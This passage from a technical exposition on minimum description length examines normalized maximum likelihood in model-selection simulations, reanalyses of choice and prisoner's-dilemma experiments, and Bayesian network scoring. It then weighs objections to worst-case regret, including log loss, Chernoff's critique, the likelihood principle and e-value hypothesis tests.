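AIC and BIC give equal penalties to theories with the same number of parameters, so they select whichever fits better. In expected utility, $\alpha$ and $\omega$ both mainly change how sharply the utility curve bends, while in the dual theory, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ separately change the height and shape of the probability curve. The dual theory can therefore mimic expected utility, and it often fits the noise better. MDL selects the dual theory only if its maximized likelihood is more than 25 times that of expected utility, since $e^{5.12-1.88} = 25.5$.

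MDL's advantage depends on this difference in flexibility. With balanced lotteries the two penalties are similar, and MDL is no better overall than AIC. Its penalty can also make it less accurate than the other methods. As noise increases, MDL loses accuracy on dual-theory data sooner than they do. It also recovers constant-sensitivity discounting less often, because hyperbolic discounting can closely match many of the patterns that constant-sensitivity discounting produces.

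Some of the errors behind cross-validation's low scores may be the right choices for someone who wants predictions rather than the true theory. Cueva explains that when the payoffs are all similar, the data contain little information about the curvature of utility, so the true theory has unstable estimates and makes unreliable predictions. A false theory with stable estimates can then predict better.

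Because the parameter ranges determine the penalty, they could have favored MDL, but Cueva did not fit them to the simulations. For the penalties in the two-parameter comparison, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ range from 0 to 1, and $\omega$ and $\delta$ from 0 to infinity. The simulated data used narrower ranges, 0.2 to 0.8 for $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\omega$ and $\delta$. The noise level was known in the simulations, which avoided a difficulty that arises with real data.

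### Choices in real experiments

When the noise level is unknown, the penalty is infinite unless the noise has a lower limit. In a reanalysis of an experiment by Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, Cueva derives this limit from the answer sheets. Each sheet divided the gap between a lottery's two prizes into 20 steps, so an answer fixes the certainty equivalent only to within one step. The corresponding standard deviation is $1/(20\sqrt{12})$ of the gap, or 1.4 percent.

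The experiment had 179 participants, each with 50 lotteries. MDL most often selected a model with one parameter for distorted probabilities, which it chose for 86 people. BIC most often selected a two-parameter model, for 70 people. AIC and cross-validation most often selected the full four-parameter model, for 76 and 78 people, while MDL selected it for only 15. MDL penalizes the full model 11.5 nats more than the one-parameter model, compared with 5.9 nats more for BIC and 3 for AIC. Doubling the noise limit would reduce MDL's 11.5-nat difference by about 2.1 nats. The limit has a sensible basis, but another defensible limit could change which model MDL selects for some people.

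Nobody knows which theory is true of these participants, so the reanalysis shows that the methods disagree but not that MDL is right. For 78 people, the full model was the best at predicting answers that weren't used in the estimation. If the aim is prediction, this counts against the simpler models that MDL chose.

A second reanalysis pools 402 answers about delayed payments, given by 67 people in an experiment by Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt. Constant sensitivity fits 0.30 nats better than hyperbolic discounting, but its penalty is 0.94 nats higher. MDL therefore selects hyperbolic discounting by 0.64 nats, a probability ratio of only 1.9, while the other methods select constant sensitivity. The noise limit comes from the data here, but it does not affect this comparison because both theories have the same number of parameters.

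Cueva could compute the penalty exactly for an experiment by Miettinen and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each of the 96 participants had one of eight possible patterns of choices, so the Shtarkov sum for one person has eight terms. A model in which people dislike unequal outcomes has two preference parameters and a complexity of 1.34 nats, slightly less than the 1.37 nats of an altruism model with only one. The best model assumes that people partly consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Its code length is 1.86 nats per person, compared with 2.08 for a code that treats all eight patterns as equally likely.

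### Learning curves and Bayesian networks

The correct grouping is also unknown in the 2006 learning-curve example from Myung and colleagues. The grouping chosen by NML, which reduced the six curves to four, beat the next best by 10 nats. The next best grouping kept one more curve separate.

Their figures are enough to compare NML with AIC and BIC, which use simpler penalties. Each distinct curve has 16 parameters, one for each stage of learning, so AIC would add a penalty of 16 nats per curve and keep all six curves separate. BIC would select the same grouping as NML, whether $n$ is the 640 responses for each point or all 61,440 responses in the experiment. The example supports a penalty that grows with the sample size, but it does not show that the exact NML penalty is better than BIC's.

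Bayesian networks provide a test with many more candidate models. To score a network, statisticians need a code for each variable given the values of its *parents*, the variables it directly depends on. The common Bayesian score, BDeu, spreads a fixed number of imaginary observations evenly over all combinations of values of the variable and its parents. If the total is 1, a two-valued variable without parents gets 1/2 of an observation for each value, but one with three two-valued parents gets 1/16 for each value under each combination of the parents' values.

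This shortens the description of a variable whose parents appear to determine it. Suppose the variable has the same value in all five cases with a particular combination of parent values. Describing those five values takes 2.0 bits if the prior adds half an observation for each possible value, but 1.2 bits if it adds 1/16 of an observation. NML takes 1.8 bits, however many parents there are. Joe Suzuki showed in 2016 that BDeu can overfit extremely when some variables completely determine another in the sample.

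Silander, Roos and Myllymäki proposed *factorized NML* in 2010, which applies NML to each variable separately for each combination of its parents' values. A later version, *quotient NML* (2018), divides the NML probability of a variable and its parents by the NML probability of the parents alone. Unlike factorized NML, it gives equal scores to networks that express the same independence relations. Both scores combine NML distributions for small parts of the network, so neither has the minimax guarantee for the network as a whole.

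In their 2019 review, Grünwald and Roos report that these scores performed consistently well in simulations and on real data. BDeu did badly when its prior matched the source poorly, while the NML scores stayed very close to Bayesian scores with a well-matched prior. A related score for Markov chains predicted well in many settings, and researchers have used it to model where proteins bind to DNA. Roos helped develop all three NML scores, and the review gives the direction of the results but not error rates. It also reports that a Bayesian score with half an imaginary observation for every value comes very close to factorized NML, so much of the improvement doesn't require NML.

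### Approximate penalties and large models

Most of Cueva's evidence, including every penalty in the simulation table, comes from Rissanen's approximation, which is least reliable for the smallest penalties. A penalty of 0.04 nats corresponds to a Shtarkov sum of 1.04. If the model's predictions lay along a straight line, data beyond the two ends would add 1 to the sum, as they do for a bounded normal mean. The penalty would then be 0.71 nats, and the difference between it and the rival theory's penalty would shrink from 1.9 to 1.4 nats. The ranking of the two theories would stay the same, but the recovery rates might change.

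Like the earlier experiment with Poisson and geometric counts, the simulations also compared only two models, one of which was true. They test whether NML recovers the true model under favorable conditions, and provide little evidence about how it performs with long lists of wrong models, where the theory predicts problems.

None of these comparisons includes a large neural network. Kenji Yamanishi and colleagues have developed workable approximations to NML for mixtures of distributions and models with several layers of hidden variables, but a deep network would need far more computation. The evidence linking description length to deep learning is less direct and comes from studying how briefly a trained network's parameters can be described. If small changes to the weights hardly change the loss, the weights need less precision and so fewer bits. Grünwald and Roos cite bounds that turn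 such short descriptions into guarantees about performance on new data, and these guarantees are informative for some real data sets. However, they apply to networks that are already trained and do not use NML to choose between networks.

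## Is worst-case regret the right standard?

Simulations show how NML performs on particular problems, but the minimax argument for it is meant to hold whatever the data are. The theorem behind the argument is proved, so any dispute has to be about its premises. There are four:

- Score a distribution by its log loss on the data.
- Compare that loss with the loss of the model's best-fitting member, chosen in hindsight.
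- Judge the distribution by the data set on which it compares worst.
- Treat all members of the model alike.

Rejecting a premise leads to a different representative. For example, averaging over a prior instead of taking the worst case gives a Bayes mixture, and favoring some members gives NML with a luckiness function. None of the premises involves a distribution that generated the data. Supporters of NML count this as a strength, but Karabatsos and Walker (2006) argue in *On the normalized maximum likelihood and Bayesian decision theory* that it means nothing.

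### The choice of log loss

Grünwald and Navarro call log loss a "weak spot" of methods like NML, because the model that predicts best by this measure may not be the best by another. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and two candidate models put the probability of heads at 0.95 and 0.45. The average log loss is 1.77 bits per toss for the 0.95 model and 1.04 bits for the 0.45 model, so log loss favors the 0.45 model. But the 0.95 model is better for guessing whether each toss will be heads or tails. Someone using it would always guess heads and be wrong on 40 percent of tosses, while someone using the 0.45 model would always guess tails and be wrong on 60 percent.

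The defense relies on two properties of log loss. First, it rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that heads has probability $p$ and states $q$ expects a loss of $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q = p$. Counting wrong calls does not reward honesty, since every stated probability above 1/2 leads to the same call. Second, log loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Squared error also rewards honesty, but it lacks this second property. If the first of three possible outcomes occurs, the forecasts (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have squared errors of 0.5 and 0.375, although they gave that outcome the same probability. Both have a log loss of 1 bit.

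These are good reasons to use log loss when nobody knows what the model will be used for. They are weaker when we know how serious each kind of error is, as in the example of calling tosses. Grünwald and Roos mention that Philip Dawid has proposed choosing models by their accumulated prediction error under other losses as well. Machine-learning researchers have found minimax strategies for many of these losses but seldom use them to select models.

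### Regret in decision theory

The benchmark in the second premise depends on which distributions are in the model. If the model contains only a fair coin, two tails have a probability of 1/4. Adding a coin that always lands heads raises the maximized likelihood of HH to 1 and leaves it at 1/4 for the other three sequences, so the Shtarkov sum is 7/4 and the NML probability of two tails falls to 1/7. The added coin could not have produced two tails, yet it can change which model is selected. A rival model containing only a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 gives two tails a probability of 0.16, which is lower than the fair coin's 1/4 but higher than the enlarged model's 1/7.

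Decision theorists have long argued about a similar effect. Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions recommended minimizing the largest expected loss. Leonard Savage, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), proposed first subtracting the loss of the best option in each state of the world, so that unavoidable losses don't count against a decision. Herman Chernoff objected in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954) that adding an option can then change the ranking of the old ones. The table shows this for a street vendor who must choose what to stock before knowing the weather.

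| Stock | Earnings if it rains | Earnings if it is dry | Largest regret without ice cream | Largest regret with ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Newspapers | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Ice cream | 1 | 7 | | 7 |

The vendor who minimizes her largest regret stocks umbrellas when she can choose only between umbrellas and newspapers. When ice cream becomes a third option, she switches to newspapers, although nothing about umbrellas or newspapers has changed.

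Jörg Stoye, in *Statistical Decisions under Ambiguity* (2011), found that minimax regret satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility theory, whereas minimizing the largest loss does not. Under the axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery between A and a third option C to a lottery between B and C with the same odds.

Neither Chernoff's objection nor Stoye's justification carries over directly to NML, because adding a member to a model does not give the statistician a new option. She may choose any distribution over the data, inside the model or not, so she could already give HH as much probability as she liked before the always-heads coin was added. The new coin only raises the standard she has to meet when the tosses are HH.

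Savage's rule, which measures regret against the best available distribution, would be useless here. For any sequence, one of the available distributions gives it probability 1 and so has zero loss, which makes regret equal to log loss. Minimizing the largest regret would then lead to the uniform distribution for every model of two tosses, so we could not compare models. NML avoids this by comparing the statistician only with members of the model. That benchmark is sensible if the aim is to measure how well the model explains the data, but we have to choose that aim ourselves, because the axioms for minimax regret do not supply it.

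The dependence on the added coin is also less strange than it first appears, because the enlarged model would have explained two heads perfectly and so deserves less credit for explaining two tails. A Bayes mixture with equal weights on the two coins gives two tails a probability of 1/8, which is even lower than 1/7. Unlike a user of NML, however, a Bayesian who finds the always-heads coin implausible can give it a small weight. Adding a member that is never the best-fitting one has no effect on NML. For example, if a model for one toss contains an always-heads coin and an always-tails coin, adding a fair coin leaves both NML probabilities at 1/2.

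It is not always obvious which distributions belong together in one model. *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* (Wallace and Dowe, 1999) gives the example of polynomials. Grouping them by degree makes $x^{23}$ simpler than $x^{32}$. Grouping them by the number of arithmetic steps reverses the order, since five successive squarings produce $x^{32}$. Each grouping gives a different set of models, and the minimax argument gives no reason to prefer either.

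Wallace and Dowe also describe a case in which the best-fitting member does not fully summarize how well the model fits. Suppose measurements are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 whose center is unknown. If the observed values span a distance $s$, the center can lie anywhere in a range of length $1-s$, and every center in that range gives the data the same likelihood. The maximized likelihood is therefore the same for all possible data, and so is the NML code length. A Bayes mixture with a uniform prior on the center gives the data a probability proportional to $1-s$, so it encodes data that span 0.5 in 5.6 fewer bits than data that span 0.99.

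Wallace and Dowe conclude that NML does not cope well with this problem. Its defenders can reply that the second premise requires equal scores, because the best-fitting member for each of these data sets fits it equally well. The number of other members that fit is evidence only for someone who has weighted the members. This reply is consistent, but it means accepting that NML cannot distinguish a model that had to be adjusted precisely from one that did not.

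In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues that a simpler class of hypotheses comes with better guarantees, but that those guarantees are relative to the class. Prior knowledge therefore has to limit how strongly we prefer simple classes. The same holds for NML, because a model with a single member has the smallest possible regret, however badly that member fits the data.

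### The worst data set

In the ten-toss example, the sequences with only heads or only tails account for 43 percent of the Shtarkov sum, which is used to score every sequence. A statistician may be sure that no real coin always lands on the same side. If she restricts the bias to values between 0.3 and 0.7, the sum falls to 2.05 and the complexity from 2.22 to 1.03 bits. A sequence with seven heads then needs 9.85 bits instead of 11.03. The fair coin needs 10, so the unknown-bias model now beats it, whereas it lost when the sum included biases she considers impossible.

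If she knows that such coins are impossible, she should leave them out of the model. The worst-case standard is for a statistician who doesn't know this or doesn't trust what she knows. She wants a guarantee that holds even if her expectations are wrong, and she can want this without believing that an opponent picks the data.

For regular models with plenty of data, guarding against the worst case adds little code length, and the resulting code is nearly the same as one designed for the data a statistician expects. NML's average excess code length stays within a bounded amount of Rissanen's lower bound, and on 1000 evenly split coin tosses, the code based on a uniform prior is less than a bit shorter than NML's.

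Guarding against the worst case can make predictions on ordinary data much worse, especially in small samples and more flexible models. In the example of threads with an unknown breaking load, an opponent who chose each load after seeing the earlier results could force nearly three times as much regret as loads fixed in advance. An ordinary series of tests rarely follows such a plan, so a forecaster who prepares for it may give up a good deal of accuracy for protection that is rarely needed.

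### Equal treatment of the members

Grünwald and Roos call NML without a luckiness function the "nicest" case, because no distribution or data set is preferred over any other. Treating them equally in terms of regret still gives some distributions more weight than others. For a coin, the Bayes mixture closest to NML uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives a total probability of 29 percent to biases below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10 percent under a uniform prior. NML has to favor extreme biases in this sense because a code can most easily fall behind the best-fitting coin on runs of heads or tails.

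Wallace and Dowe reject the aim of neutrality, as Wallace and Freeman had earlier. One response is to build prior knowledge into NML through prior probabilities. Shiffrin, Chandramouli and Grünwald do this in *Bayes Factors, Relations to Minimum Description Length, and Overlapping Model Classes* with a variant called NML\*, which they describe as closely related to the Bayes factor. Equal treatment then becomes a default for people without relevant knowledge, which is easier to defend than a rule for everyone.

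### Does the absence of a true distribution matter?

Karabatsos and Walker derived NML from Bayesian decision theory, in which one chooses the option with the smallest expected loss given one's beliefs. As Grünwald and Navarro reconstruct it, the derivation assumes that the data come from an unknown distribution $G$ and that the statistician's beliefs about $G$ follow a *Dirichlet process*, a prior over all distributions rather than over the members of one model. She chooses a parameter value from one of the candidate models. Her loss is assumed to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the chosen distribution from $G$, plus a penalty for the model. The derivation also assumes that this penalty is the parametric complexity, $\ln C_n$.

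A Dirichlet process has a setting that determines how much an initial guess about $G$ counts relative to the data. Karabatsos and Walker let it go to zero, so that the statistician's predictions match the observed frequencies exactly. Within each model, the best choice is then the maximum likelihood estimate. Between models, the best choice minimizes

$$-\ln m(x^n) + \ln C_n,$$

which is the NML code length. The derivation explicitly assumes a true distribution. Karabatsos and Walker conclude that NML's supposed freedom from such an assumption is "a meaningless point".

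Grünwald and Navarro accept the mathematics but reply that the derivation assumes the penalty it should explain. Replacing $\ln C_n$ with $\frac k2\ln n$ yields BIC, and replacing it with $k$ yields AIC. These criteria can disagree. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, the unknown-bias model fits 2.01 nats better than the fair coin. The penalty is 1 nat for AIC, 2.30 for BIC and 2.58 for NML, so AIC selects the unknown bias while BIC and NML select the fair coin. The same derivation supports all three, and would even support a penalty of zero for one's favorite model and infinity for every other. In Shtar'kov's argument, by contrast, the penalty follows from the problem as the smallest regret anyone can guarantee.

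They also object to the conclusion, because a derivation that assumes a true distribution does not invalidate one that makes no such assumption. The new derivation is also more restrictive, since it works only for a very unusual prior. In the limit, that prior puts all its weight on distributions with a single possible value, under which every observation would be the same. Karabatsos and Walker published a rejoinder, but these two objections to the 2006 argument seem decisive.

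Defining regret without assuming a true distribution does have practical value. A conventional test with a 1 percent error rate limits how often one rejects a true hypothesis. Grünwald and Navarro point out that the 1 percent no longer has a clear meaning if neither hypothesis is true. Real data also contain features that the models rule out. For example, rounded measurements often include repeated values, which have probability zero under a normal distribution. The NML code length still measures how well a model would have predicted such data.

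That benefit is limited to the data already observed. Grünwald and Navarro acknowledge that if the process behind the data can change arbitrarily after the last observation, every method may predict badly. Anyone who selects a model for later use therefore has to assume some connection between past and future data, an assumption the minimax argument avoids only because it doesn't cover future data.

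### Data that never occurred

The *likelihood principle* holds that the likelihood function contains all the evidence the data provide about a parameter, so two experiments that lead to the same likelihood function should lead to the same conclusions. Wallace and Dowe argue that NML seriously violates this principle, because the Shtarkov sum depends on data that the experiment could have produced but did not.

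Suppose one researcher decides to toss a coin ten times, and another decides to toss it until the third tail. Both record the same sequence of seven heads and three tails, with a tail at the end. The likelihood is $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$ in both cases. For the researcher who fixed the number of tosses, the Shtarkov sum is 4.66 and the sequence costs 11.03 bits. For the one who waited for the third tail, the sum runs over every possible number of tosses $N$:

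$$\sum_{N=3}^\infty \binom{N-1}{2}\left(\frac3N\right)^3\left(1-\frac3N\right)^{N-3}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sequences in which the third tail comes on toss $N$. For large $N$, each term is close to $0.67/N$, so the sum is infinite and NML does not exist. The same is true when someone tosses until the first head.

Wallace and Dowe give the example of a laboratory experiment that is to stop after 100 successes or 3000 trials, whichever comes first. It reaches 100 successes after 469 trials. An assistant then discovers that the equipment would have broken down after 500 trials, so the real limit was 500. They ask which limit gives the correct complexity, and why a breakdown that never happened should matter.

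The difference between the two complexities is quite small, although Wallace and Dowe describe it as substantial. The Shtarkov sum is about 27.7 with a limit of 3000 trials and 20.4 with a limit of 500, so the complexities are 4.79 and 4.35 bits. Lowering the limit from 3000 to 500 makes the data 1.36 times as probable under the model. If the planned limit had been 300,000, the complexity would have been 5.53 bits. The objection is therefore mainly one of principle as long as there is some limit. Wallace and Dowe admit that their own minimum message length method might also count as violating the likelihood principle, but say its violations are insignificant.

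One reply draws on Grünwald and Roos's argument for representing a model by one distribution, which is that a good fit means little if the model could have fitted almost anything. The likelihood principle concerns what can be inferred about $\theta$ from the data, and both researchers in the example get the same estimate of 0.7. The Shtarkov sum instead measures how much the model could have adapted to the data that each experiment might have produced.

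This answers the charge that it is irrational to consider unobserved data, but it does not show that the score must depend on the stopping rule. The add-half rule predicts each toss from the earlier ones, and its probabilities total 1 in both experiments. It gives the recorded sequence a code length of 10.84 bits whether the researcher planned ten tosses or waited for the third tail. A Bayes mixture with a uniform prior gives 10.37 bits either way. NML depends on the stopping rule because it minimizes the largest regret over all the data the experiment could produce, and the stopping rule determines which data are possible. A statistician who accepts the likelihood principle can therefore still use a universal distribution, but she has to give up exact minimax regret.

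### Hypothesis tests and e-values

Supporters of MDL no longer insist on NML for every purpose. Grünwald and Navarro suspected in 2009 that some researchers, including themselves, had overemphasized it, since it is only one of at least five good ways to construct a universal distribution. Grünwald and Roos also accept distributions designed for a particular task, such as the switch distribution and those for hypothesis tests that must limit the *Type I error*, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

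Such tests use *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The probability that it reaches 20 when the null hypothesis is true is therefore at most 1/20. Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald (2025), in *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values*, explain that researchers can also multiply e-values from separate batches of data. The product is still an e-value even if the earlier results led them to collect more data, whereas ordinary p-values cannot be combined this way.

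If the null hypothesis is a single distribution $p_0$, any distribution $q$ over the data gives an e-value $q(x^n)/p_0(x^n)$, because the average of this ratio under $p_0$ is the total probability under $q$, which is 1. NML can therefore serve as $q$. In the comparison with a fair coin, the e-value is $1024/4.66$, or about 220, for ten heads and 1.5 for eight heads.

We still have to choose $q$, which again means choosing between worst-case regret and worst-case loss. Good e-values become large quickly when the alternative hypothesis is true, so researchers measure a test by the average logarithm of its e-value. *Growth-Optimal E-Variables and an extension to the multivariate Csiszár-Sanov-Chernoff Theorem* (Grünwald, Hao and Balsubramani, 2024) compares two aims. The first is to maximize this average in the worst case over the alternative. The second, a regret criterion, is to lose as little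 as possible relative to the test that one would have chosen in hindsight.

Suppose the null hypothesis is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin with a bias of at least 0.6. In the worst case the bias is exactly 0.6, so the absolute criterion uses that coin as $q$. Its e-value is 1.22 for six heads in ten tosses and only 6.2 for ten heads, so it can never reach 20 with ten tosses. If we instead compare with the best bias in hindsight, $q$ is the NML distribution for biases from 0.6 to 1, whose Shtarkov sum is 2.57. The e-value then falls to 0.48 for six heads but rises to about 398 for ten. Maximizing worst-case growth gives the best growth rate when the bias is hardest to detect, while minimizing regret can give much larger e-values when the bias is easier to detect.

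Grünwald and colleagues say that, for some alternatives, whether regret is the better standard depends on the situation. For alternatives that surround the null hypothesis in several dimensions, they cannot characterize the absolute solution in general, but Shtar'kov's construction solves the regret problem exactly. So part of the case for regret is that it is mathematically tractable. They also note that information theorists do not consider regret on individual data sets inherently better than redundancy, the expected excess relative to the true distribution.

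When the null hypothesis has unknown parameters, NML can be the wrong distribution to represent it. Suppose the null hypothesis is that two tosses come from a coin of unknown bias, and the alternative is that the tosses always differ, with HT and TH equally likely. The alternative gives HT a probability of 0.5 and the null hypothesis's NML distribution gives it 0.1, a ratio of 5. But a fair coin produces a mixed result half the time, so the ratio averages 2.5 under a fair coin. It is therefore not an e-value, which can average at most 1 under any distribution in the null hypothesis. NML gives HT so little probability because it assigns 0.8 to HH and TT, which are impossible under the alternative.

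In a valid test, the null hypothesis's representative has to depend on the alternative. Among all Bayes mixtures of the null hypothesis's members, it is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the alternative's representative. In the example this is the fair coin. The e-value for a mixed result is then 0.5/0.25 = 2, and the average e-value under a bias of $\theta$ is $4\theta(1-\theta)$, which never exceeds 1.

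Giuffrida and colleagues give formulas that apply to a common problem, the comparison of two groups. Suppose nine of ten patients recover with one treatment and two of ten with another. Let each member of the alternative fix the number of recoveries in each group and make all arrangements with those numbers equally likely. There are 121 such pairs of numbers, and NML gives each a probability of 1/121. Each member of the null hypothesis fixes only the total number of recoveries, which is 11 here. Ten of the 121 pairs add up to 11, so the correct representative of the null hypothesis gives this total a probability of 10/121. The resulting e-value is

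$$\frac{\binom{20}{11}}{\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{2}}\cdot\frac{1/121}{10/121} \approx 37.$$

This is enough to reject the hypothesis that the treatments are equally effective at the 5 percent level, and the guarantee also holds if the patients recover independently with the same unknown probability. If NML also represented the null hypothesis, each of the 21 possible totals would get a probability of 1/21, and the ratio would be about 65, which overstates the evidence and has no such guarantee.

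Regret still guides the choice of the alternative's representative. Giuffrida and colleagues define the regret of an e-value as the average growth lost by not knowing the true parameter of the alternative. Finding the e-value with the smallest worst-case regret is usually infeasible. But they prove that an e-value's worst-case regret is never larger than the worst-case redundancy of the distribution in its numerator, so NML and suitable Bayes mixtures keep it small. Choosing the denominator correctly also gives a difference in code lengths a Type I error guarantee, which MDL had lacked. They consider this a natural solution for comparing two models, but the extension to more than two remains open.
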